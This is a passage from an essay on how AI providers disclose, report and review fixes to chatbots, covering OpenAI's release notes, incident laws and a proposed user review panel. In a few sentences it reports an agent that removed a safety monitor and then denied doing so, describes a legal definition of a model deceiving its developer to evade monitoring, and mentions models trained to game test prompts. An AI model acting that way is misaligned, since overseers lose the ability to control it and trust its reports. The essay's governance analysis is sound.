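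It is harder to tell whether the edit would have met the drift trigger, because that depends on the threshold. Suppose the fixed set has 1,000 prompts, and in 50 of them a user shares a plan or a piece of writing. If the edit noticeably changes 40 of those 50 answers and 10 of the other 950, it changes 5 percent of answers overall. A 3 percent threshold would have required OpenAI to update its documentation, but a 10 percent threshold would not have, even though the edit changed four fifths of the answers it was aimed at. A drift test should therefore report results by subject as well as overall.

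The heart drug instruction is just as short, but it could impose the heaviest duty on the provider. If the safety prompts include questions about doses, a blanket refusal changes a whole group of answers and sets off the capability trigger. A full evaluation can take weeks, so the rules would have to let the provider keep the fix running in the meantime. Otherwise they would protect the integrity of the safety report but leave people taking the drug at risk.

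The component trigger covers parts of the system around the model but, oddly, not the weights. The faulty GPT-4o update, which consisted of new weights, would have required disclosure only if it passed a threshold for capability or drift. A drift test might have missed it if few of the prompts invited praise. The simplest remedy is to add weights to the list of components, so that the provider has to log every new version.

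Abraham and Bucknall present their thresholds as illustrations and expect providers to resist them. They also warn that a company could train its model to give steady answers to the test prompts while its other behavior changed. Changing the prompts regularly, or keeping some of them private, would make this harder. The component trigger has the advantage of requiring no measurement, since an engineer who edits a system prompt knows that she has edited it.

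### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to its models and explain their limitations. Further down the same post, it made a weaker commitment, to *try* to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. Readers can check its record since then in its Model Release Notes, a public list of dated entries.

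| Change | How OpenAI disclosed it |
| --- | --- |
| System instructions for making images, May 2025 | An entry dated May 12 |
| New version of o4-mini, about June 1, 2025 | No entry until the rollback on June 6 |
| Shorter thinking times for GPT-5.2, January 10, 2026 | An entry 25 days later |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, January 2026 | An entry dated January 22 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's tone and style, February 2026 | An entry dated February 10 |
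| Test of lower reasoning effort, July 2026 | An executive's post on X, and no entry |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's writing style, summer 2026 | A separate announcement, and no entry by August 22 |

OpenAI has kept much of the promise. The May 12 entry disclosed a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions, the kind of change that companies usually make without announcing it. A March 2026 entry even covered a reduction in teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also announced the February 2026 update, which Altman described as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

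The cuts to thinking time are the clearest failure of disclosure. OpenAI made two deliberate cuts and one accidental cut on January 10, but explained them only when it fixed the accidental one on February 4. Its entries on January 22 and January 29 did not mention them. The delay in disclosing the accidental cut is forgivable, since nobody can announce a mistake before noticing it. But OpenAI knew about the deliberate cuts from the start, and for 25 days a subscriber who got a hasty answer to a hard question had no way to learn that the model was spending less time on it.

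The distinction between a model and a setting matters little to a user whose answers got worse. OpenAI might argue that it promised to announce changes to *models* and that thinking time is a setting, but that is hard to reconcile with the company's conclusion in May 2025 that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

In a similar case in July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who heads core products at OpenAI, wrote on X that a test had briefly reduced the model's reasoning effort and that the company had reversed it (Android Authority, *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI also cut the amount of text the model can handle at once from 372,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 272,000. That week Sottiaux also announced good news on X, such as a temporary lifting of usage limits (Willison, 2026). A post on X reaches people who follow Sottiaux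 or read the technology press. As of late August, the Model Release Notes contained nothing about the test or the smaller limit.

OpenAI properly announced the change to GPT-5.6 Sol's style, but not in its release notes. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that the model now gives more focused answers and offers a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". This bears directly on flattery, the fault that led to the promise, so a reader following OpenAI's work on it through the release notes would have missed an important step.

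OpenAI has done less well at keeping the part of its promise about limitations. In June 2025, it gave excellent notice that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice feature could cause odd changes of pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The five entries on tone and style between January and May 2026 have no section on limitations, although the one from May 28 did tell users that they would lose canvas, an editing feature, with two of the models. Making a model more conversational, or trimming its caveats, probably had drawbacks for some people, though OpenAI may have found none beyond the loss of canvas.

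OpenAI has been more reliable about announcing improvements than about announcing cuts in computing, which save it money. Seven changes are too few to prove a pattern, and the undisclosed version of o4-mini doesn't fit this one. Still, a company's judgment of what is worth mentioning is least reliable when it has a reason to keep quiet. A component trigger would have covered the changes to thinking times because it includes computing per answer.

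The release notes also lack an edit history. Each entry has a date, but a reader can't tell from the page alone whether OpenAI added or reworded something later. Abraham and Bucknall dealt with this by checking Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date. Providers could make this unnecessary by keeping their notes in a public repository with a full edit history, as OpenAI already does for its Model Spec.

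### When a provider may keep details back

The best argument against full disclosure is that it helps people get around a fix. If a provider discovers that a certain phrasing gets its model to help design a pathogen, publishing the phrasing along with the new filter would be reckless, because people will try variations on it and other companies' models may have the same weakness.

OpenAI was sensible in what it disclosed about its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and that they will get in the way of some legitimate users, who can retry their requests on a less capable model. It also named the types of safeguard it uses, but not exactly what triggers them. Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, found the account "low on details, for understandable reasons". A security engineer whose request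 fails still learns that a filter may be responsible and what she can do about it.

Hiding the existence of a fix rarely protects anyone, because an abuser discovers a new filter the first time it blocks him. He is also more willing to keep testing the system than a nurse with a patient waiting, so hiding that a change was made mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong.

As an exception, a provider can delay disclosing a fix that abusers can't see. Suppose a provider quietly starts logging requests from a group that is using its model to prepare a cyberattack, so that the police can identify them. Announcing this would end the investigation. The provider should still set a disclosure date in advance, and have somebody outside the team extend it if the investigation runs longer. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in someone's software commonly give the maker 90 days to repair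 it before they publish.

A provider can also commit to an account before it is ready to publish it. On the day of the fix, it publishes a hash of the new system prompt combined with some random characters, which keep outsiders from guessing the text. Three months later, it releases the prompt and the random characters, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the prompt wasn't rewritten in the meantime. This doesn't prove that the prompt was in use or that there was no second one. But it would have made it harder for a company like xAI, whose public collection of prompts lacked the line it later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, to change its account afterward.

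Experiments raise a smaller problem. If OpenAI had told users in July that it was testing lower reasoning effort on them, some would have imagined that their answers were worse. It is reasonable to delay the notice briefly, until the test ends. The notice should give the dates and the share of users affected, so that a programmer who was chasing an error during the test knows that the test may have caused it.

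Lawyers may also advise silence because they fear an explanation could be used in a lawsuit. US courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof that the maker was negligent, although that rule may not protect a frank account of what went wrong. That risk only justifies wording the explanation carefully. For example, a statement that on Sunday the chatbot stopped answering questions about doses admits very little.

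### Notices that people will read

Users can also receive too many notices. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, which is separate from the Model Release Notes, has 14 dated entries from August 10 to September 10, 2026, and many of them cover several changes. These include restaurant reservations, sticker packs and a Snake game that some users can play while they wait for an image. In the September 3 entry, OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra comes with additional monitoring that may pause or stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions. That change matters a great deal to someone who leaves an agent working overnight, but it is listed just above a plugin for customer support tickets.

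If every edited system prompt produced an email to every user, most people would soon delete the emails unread, including the one about the heart drug. A provider can avoid this by using different channels for different readers:

- A complete public log, in a format that software can read, records every change to weights, prompts, classifiers and routing. Developers and researchers can set up alerts for the parts they rely on.
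- A message inside the product appears when a change affects what somebody is doing. The carer sees it when the chatbot refuses her question about doses, and a student who only asks about French verbs never does.
- An email goes to everyone affected by a serious loss, such as the removal of a feature they use or a fault that may have given them dangerous advice.

The message inside the product would probably help the most, because it reaches people when they need it. It also takes little extra work, since the provider already writes the text of the refusal.

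A provider could abuse this arrangement by recording embarrassing changes only in the log and emailing users about trivial ones. It should therefore decide in advance which effects call for which channel. For example, it could require a message in the product for any new refusal that affects more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Providers can also disclose a fix in stages. They should publish a first notice with the fix, stating what changed and for whom. They can explain the cause and side effects within days, once they know them, and should publish a closing notice when the fix ends or becomes permanent. OpenAI came close to this with its two posts about GPT-4o's flattery, but its Model Release Notes still have no entry for the system prompt edit that preceded the rollback.

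### What the law makes providers report

The main laws on AI incidents cover a much narrower set of events, and the reports go to governments.

| Law | What providers must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
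| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

The European duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The code of practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines for a first report. A provider has 2 days after it learns of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

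If the chatbot's advice about the heart drug killed someone, a provider that had signed the code would have 10 days to inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its reports would also have to cover the fix, because the duty includes reporting corrective measures. But officials may not disclose confidential information, and Article 55 gives the carers no right to see the report.

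The same deaths would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from losing control of a model. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

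In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, which comes close to that last category. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on how much risk it revealed, and OpenAI is the first to judge that. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only if they know about them. The companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

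New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its general deadline is the shortest of the three and runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It targets the same large risks as California's law, so it also won't cover most of the fixes that ChatGPT users notice.

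Another provision of SB 53 comes closest to requiring a public notice. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Abraham and Bucknall's complaint about undefined terms applies to "substantially modified". A retrained model might qualify, but one new line in a system prompt almost certainly would not, even if it stopped the model from discussing medicine with millions of people.

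For now, the public learns about many incidents because a company chooses to describe them. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one such disclosure, from September 2026. These accounts are valuable, but the company decides which incidents to include and when to publish them.

None of the three incident laws would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about its shorter thinking times in January 2026 or its prompt edit in April 2025. European consumer law might have, if the change harmed a subscriber's use of the service enough. If lawmakers want users to hear about ordinary fixes, they could require providers to publicly log every component they change within, say, three days. OpenAI did this for o4-mini in June 2025 with one sentence.

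## Who reviews a fix afterwards, and what they can change

A public log shows what a provider changed, but it doesn't let anyone overturn the change. After an incident, a provider may also publish a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and what it did about it. In a review, someone else judges the fix and can confirm, alter or reverse it. OpenAI's long post of May 2, 2025, about GPT-4o's flattery was a good post-mortem, but as far as outsiders know, no review followed.

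### Explaining a fix and answering for it

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a single journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition works for companies too. Under this definition, a company that publishes a great deal but gives no one the right to question it is not accountable.

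OpenAI's post is a borderline case. Bovens accepts that an organization can voluntarily take on the duty to explain itself, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence. But OpenAI addressed the public at large and chose which questions to answer. A forum in Bovens's sense could have put Georgetown Law's questions about the incident directly to OpenAI, and the company would have had some obligation to reply.

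Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organization, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold the organization to account. Willison was praising the virtue when he expressed delight at OpenAI's candor. Users are safer with a mechanism, because a company may be candid about one incident and silent about the next, more embarrassing one.

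A review needs more power than Bovens's minimum requires. He counts ombudsmen as accountability forums even though many cannot enforce their findings, and he treats the power to block or amend a decision as one possible consequence among several. For the carers who lost correct answers about doses in the heart drug case, that power matters most, because fining the provider would not restore those answers.

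When many people contributed to a decision, a forum also has to decide whether to hold responsible the organization, its head, any one member, or each person in proportion to what they did. For a fast fix, the organization is usually the right choice. If a review punishes an engineer for editing a system prompt at midnight, the next engineer will wait for a manager's approval while people take double doses. Blaming an individual makes more sense when that person deliberately got around the company's checks, as xAI said someone did in May 2025.

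### Four conditions for health insurers

In 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin wrote about private companies with a similar problem. A health insurer cannot pay for everything, and reasonable people disagree about what it should cover. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Daniels came to believe that theories of justice are too general to settle such disputes. He and Sabin therefore looked for a procedure that would give the people who lose out a reason to accept the insurer's authority. They proposed four conditions, which *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces to their 1997 article:

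- Publicity: the insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in response.
- Enforcement: regulation makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

The relevance condition needs some adjustment for AI. *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* uses a version in which relevant reasons concern how to meet the diverse needs of a covered population with limited resources. A chatbot has no fixed stock of answers, so refusing a carer's question doesn't free up an answer for a patient. But the provider still puts one group's needs ahead of another's, and it should base that choice on a reason both groups can recognize as relevant, such as the danger of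 an overdose, and not on the danger of an embarrassing headline.

Meeting all four conditions would not make a fix correct. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, which applies them to digital health, compares this to a fair trial, after which someone can accept a not-guilty verdict as legitimate and still believe the defendant did it. A carer could likewise accept a refusal she thinks is too cautious, provided she'd had a real chance to challenge it.

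OpenAI's April 2025 rollback did fairly well on publicity and relevance, but the company offered no appeal, and nobody could have enforced one. A feedback form doesn't count as an appeal because the company doesn't have to answer.

Relevance is the easiest condition to meet on paper. OpenAI's rule against making users emotionally reliant on a model meets it, but a widower who wants the rule switched off still has nobody to appeal to.

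### Acting first and taking comments later in US rulemaking

US federal agencies offer the closest working model for a review after the fact. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider written comments from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an agency may skip these steps if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and briefly states its reasons in the rule.

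"Impracticable" mostly covers emergencies and tight deadlines, and "unnecessary" covers changes too minor for the public to care about. Prior comment is contrary to the public interest if announcing the change would itself do harm. During the 1970s oil crisis, for example, advance notice of a price freeze could have set off a rush to raise prices.

Courts make the final decision on whether an agency had good cause to skip prior public comment, and they interpret the exception narrowly. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a court let the Federal Aviation Administration skip prior comment on safety rules after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. But speculation about possible harm is not enough, nor is the fact that a rule is temporary. An agency also generally cannot rely on an emergency that its own delay created or made worse. If a court finds that the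 agency lacked good cause, it will often cancel the rule.

In the US, an agency has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one, so the law is stricter about undoing a rule than the earlier argument for rollbacks suggests. At least one court has also held that an agency cannot skip those steps by declaring its own rule unlawful, because the public may have views on whether the rule is defective. A provider that justifies changing a model's behavior by calling that behavior a defect is making the kind of claim that this court wanted the public to be able to dispute.

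Agencies that issue a rule without first taking public comments often invite them afterwards. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency typically promises to answer significant comments and issue a final version. When an agency expects nobody to oppose a change, it can use a direct final rule, which it withdraws if it receives a serious objection.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in procedure, gives nonbinding advice on interim rules in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). Under that advice, an agency that issues an interim rule should allow at least 30 days for comments, and in most cases at least 60. People should be able to comment on whether there was good cause as well as on the rule. The agency should state the rule's expiry date, if it has one, and finish by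 publishing a new rule that answers all significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one.

### What agencies did with the comments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice counted what happened next for major rules, which include those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. The table combines figures from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) and *Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

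| | Rules from 2003 to 2010 | Rules from January 2013 to January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules examined | 123 issued without a prior proposal | 116 interim final rules |
| Agency invited comments | 77 | 115 |
| Agency later issued a follow-up rule | 51 of those 77 | 52 of all 116 |
| No follow-up rule | 26 of those 77 | 64 of all 116 |

GAO reports an increase in the share of rules that invited comments, from 63 to 99 percent. Much of the increase may come from which rules were counted, since the later count covers only interim final rules, which usually invite comments. The earlier sample also included 35 rules whose content the agency had no discretion to change.

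Agencies do not always follow up after inviting comments. More than half of the interim rules in the later count never got a final version. Some probably didn't need one, since 30 of the 116 governed a pandemic loan program that has since closed. But in the earlier sample, one agency received 4,627 comments on its definition of a pre-existing condition for health insurance and had not published a response by the time GAO reported.

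GAO found that agencies had changed 31 of the 51 rules they revisited in the earlier sample, most often in response to public comments. For example, after comments on an interim rule about screening air cargo, the Department of Homeland Security removed two requirements, which made the rule cheaper to follow. Agencies may be more likely to revisit rules they already want to change, so 31 out of 51 probably overstates how often comments would lead to changes if agencies revisited every rule.

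An expiry date would make it harder to leave a rule in place without reviewing it. A bill introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress would have ended most interim rules after 180 days, but only if the agency had not begun the ordinary procedure for making a final rule. An agency could have kept its interim rule in force by starting that procedure and never finishing it. A better deadline would apply to the final decision.

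### Where a company differs from an agency

An agency must take public comment before it makes a rule, unless it has good cause to skip this step. If it skips comment without good cause, a court can strike down the rule. AI providers usually have no legal duty to consult their users, so they don't need such an exception, and they can ignore any comments they do invite.

Chatbot users are also in a weaker position to comment than people affected by an agency's rule. The agency publishes the rule's text, and many of those affected are companies with lawyers to interpret it. Chatbot users may not have the new system prompt, and even if they did, they couldn't be sure how the model would apply it. A carer who wants to comment on a refusal would first have to try a range of questions to find out which ones the model refuses.

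An agency also gets its authority from an elected legislature, which can take it away. A provider's authority comes from owning the system and from terms of service that most people accept without reading. Unlike most people subject to a federal rule, users can leave, but their leaving doesn't change the rule for those who stay.

A provider's task is in some ways easier than an agency's. A provider can reach people inside the product at the moment a fix affects them, replay old conversations to measure what the fix does, and reverse most fixes within a day. It therefore has less excuse than an agency for leaving comments unanswered for months.

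### Choosing a reviewer

No single reviewer is quick, independent, well informed and powerful at once. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Reviewer | Time to a decision | Power over the fix | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal board | Hours or days | Full, if management agrees | Works for the provider |
| Outside auditor | Weeks | Whatever the provider grants | Findings can expire with the next change |
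| User panel | Days, if it already exists | Whatever the provider grants | May leave out the people most affected |
| Regulator | Months or longer | Orders and settlements | Limited to breaches of the law |
| Court | Often years | Binding orders | Needs someone to sue |

On the first night after an incident, only an internal board can realistically review a fix, because it can read the logs and its members know the system. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law and explicit rulings to settle hard cases. The comparison fits what happens after an incident, except that OpenAI's own employees make the rulings. A board of employees can assess whether a fix works, but it is badly placed to judge whether the company had the right to impose it.

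Outside auditors are more independent, but a provider can change a system right after they audit it. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini argues that changes to a model should trigger new audits, because fixed intervals are unrelated to when the provider changes it. If a company edits its system prompt on Monday to fix a problem and again on Thursday, an auditor's approval of Monday's version does not cover the later edit.

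Facchini also points out that Bovens's definition of accountability assumes that whoever explains a system controls it. A pharmacy that builds an advice service on a provider's model has to explain the new refusals to its customers, although it did not choose them and cannot remove them. The auditor must therefore be able to question both the provider and the pharmacy.

User panels can bring in knowledge that employees and auditors lack. *Accountability for reasonableness*, a medical journal editorial about committees that decide on new treatments, notes that three lay members of a cancer committee were more effective than the only lay member of a cardiac committee. Two committees are weak evidence, but one patient among a dozen specialists plausibly says less than three would. Bovens warns that public panels often have no power to judge or impose consequences, in which case they can only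 advise.

The best evidence that users can do more than advise comes from small online communities. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members of a group chat change their shared bot's instructions without writing code. A member proposes a change, others edit and test it, and the group deploys it once enough of them agree. The system also generates example conversations that show how the bot would behave in situations the members may not have considered. In an online experiment, participants found these examples more useful than standard test cases for spotting possible improvements and disagreements. Six Discord communities then used the system for five days and adapted their bots to their own needs.

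The example conversations help reviewers catch a common weakness of quick fixes. Kuo and colleagues cite research showing that people without AI expertise tend to write instructions for one situation and fail to check others. An engineer working at midnight could easily do the same. A panel that read twenty conversations where the heart drug rule applied would soon notice that it also blocked questions about vitamins.

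Five days is too short to show whether people would keep taking part, or how they would respond if a change they approved turned out badly. The communities were also far smaller than a provider's user base. Members of a chat group share some norms, each group had its own bot, and anyone who dislikes the result can join another group. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who share its defaults, so most could never take part in such a discussion. A random panel of a few dozen users could use the same method, but everyone else would have to accept decisions made by strangers.

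Even a community's own members can overlook the people outside it. Kuo and colleagues mention that experienced Wikipedia editors built bots to undo vandalism, but the bots also discouraged newcomers, whom Wikipedia was trying to keep.

Regulators can demand documents that a provider would not show a panel. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead it to change how it designs its models. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a poorly made fix may not count as either if the company disclosed it honestly.

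Courts can order a company to act. Jess Asato has asked the High Court in London for such an order over xAI's image tools. Bovens regards accountability to courts as the least ambiguous kind, because judges apply detailed legal standards. Most chatbot behavior has no such standards yet. Courts are also far too slow to review a two-week stopgap while it is in place, as the Raine family's suit against OpenAI illustrates.

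### A review schedule for one stopgap

To review a stopgap, a provider could combine an internal board, which acts at once, with an outside panel set up before the incident. For example, suppose a provider has instructed its AI to refuse all questions about doses until engineers repair the drug database. The panel might consist of two pharmacists and three users, one of whom takes heart medicine and one of whom looks after a sick relative.

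| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (Sunday) | The internal board approves the instruction. The provider publishes a notice with an expiry date 14 days away and records its evidence of danger. |
| 1 to 9 | Users comment through a link in each refusal. Staff replay old questions to measure what the rule blocks. |
| 10 | The provider publishes the results and proposes to lift, narrow or renew the rule. |
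| 12 | The panel decides and publishes its reasons, with answers to the main objections. |
| 14 | The decision takes effect. If there is none, the rule shrinks to the heart drug alone. |

Nine days is much less than the Administrative Conference recommends, but an agency's rule may stay in force for years, while this one lasts two weeks. The panel can renew the rule once, for 30 days. To keep it longer, the provider has to consult users, as it would for any new rule.

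Suppose the replay covers 10,000 questions about doses from the week before the fix. Of these, 200 concerned the heart drug, and the old answers to 60 of them were dangerous. Pharmacists check 3,000 of the other 9,800 answers and find none dangerous. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or up to ten dangerous answers a week. The panel can use the logs to estimate this remaining risk, but it has to judge for itself whether the risk justifies withholding 9,800 answers.

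In the comments, a nurse points out something the replay missed, which is that the heart drug is sold under two brand names and a narrower rule mentioning only one would leave some patients unprotected. The panel narrows the rule to the heart drug under both names, asks that other dose answers include a reminder to consult a pharmacist, and explains why it rejected requests to lift the rule completely. A hospice that still gets wrongful refusals can appeal, and the panel must answer within a week.

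This schedule meets the conditions of publicity, relevance and appeal. The enforcement condition is harder to meet, because the provider created the panel and could dissolve it. The provider could write the panel's powers into its terms of service and promise publicly to carry out decisions within two days. In the United States, breaking such a promise might count as a deceptive practice, which would give the Federal Trade Commission a reason to step in. A law requiring a review would be more reliable, but none covers ordinary fixes of this kind.

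### Whether reviewers defer to a fix that is already running

By the time the panel meets, the instruction has been running for almost two weeks, the incident is out of the news, and the easiest decision is to leave things as they are. US courts used to worry about a similar problem with agency rules issued before public comment. One court wrote that commenting after an agency has made the crucial decisions is different from taking part in making them, and some courts upheld such rules only if the agency had kept an open mind. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected that test and treated comments on an interim rule as equivalent to comments on a proposed one.

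GAO's figures suggest that failing to decide is a bigger problem than deferring to the existing rule. Agencies changed three fifths of the rules they revisited in the earlier sample, but never issued final versions of most of the interim rules in the later one. An expiry date addresses the failure to decide, because the rule lapses if the provider delays. To reduce deference, the panel should ask whether it would adopt the rule today if it were not already running, and should include no one who took part in approving it on Sunday.

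Reviewers may also be too hostile to a fix. The carers know what they lost, but a person saved from an overdose by a refusal won't know it. The panel will hear mostly from people who want the rule removed, so it needs the provider's evidence of danger as well as the comments.

### Whether anyone could review so many patches

A provider that put every edited prompt through a 14-day review could not keep editing prompts and still review them properly. If it makes 1,000 changes a year and the panel spends two days on each, the panel needs 2,000 working days a year.

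Most changes don't need a panel review. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 are corrections, such as fixing a misspelled drug name, which the provider only has to log. It treats another 40 like direct final rules, announcing each one and sending it to the panel only if someone raises a serious objection. The remaining 10 get the full schedule because they take away answers or features that many people use. If four of the 40 draw serious objections, the panel has 14 reviews, which take 28 days a year.

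With hundreds of millions of users, somebody will object to almost any change, so the number of complaints can't be used to choose which changes go to the panel. The Administrative Conference judges comments by their content, and counts one as significant if it explains why a rule is inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. The nurse's point about brand names meets that standard, while "I hate this" doesn't. Someone outside the team that made the change should sort the comments, since that team has an interest in finding none of them significant.

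A provider could still avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. The panel should therefore be able to review any change on its own initiative and to treat related changes as one.

### Whether a majority could vote away protection

In the heart drug case, thousands of people might ask for their answers back, while only a few dozen might write that they had nearly taken a double dose. The patients would lose if the panel counted comments as votes. It should instead follow US rulemaking, where an agency has to consider the arguments people submit, and one well-documented letter can outweigh 5,000 copies of a form. The relevance condition supports this, because the number of people a protection annoys is weak evidence of how badly its loss would hurt the others.

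The risk is greater where users decide directly, as in the Discord communities. In a group of 50, 45 members might enjoy a bot that jokes about people's weight. A provider can limit this risk by setting protections that no panel or vote can remove. The chatbot would then refuse to recommend a lethal dose however many people wanted it to, and the panel would decide only how much else it refuses.

Where a law exists, such as the European Union's ban on AI nudification tools, a legislature has set the floor. Elsewhere the provider sets it, and the users it binds have had little or no say. A floor can also be too high, which harms a different minority, such as people in severe pain who need frank answers about high doses of opioids. The provider should therefore limit the floor to a few rules and open them to slower consultation at fixed intervals, with places reserved for the people they protect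 and the people they restrict. Some of these people will not be users. For example, a panel of only X users would have excluded a woman who had never had an X account but whose photo someone gave to Grok to undress.
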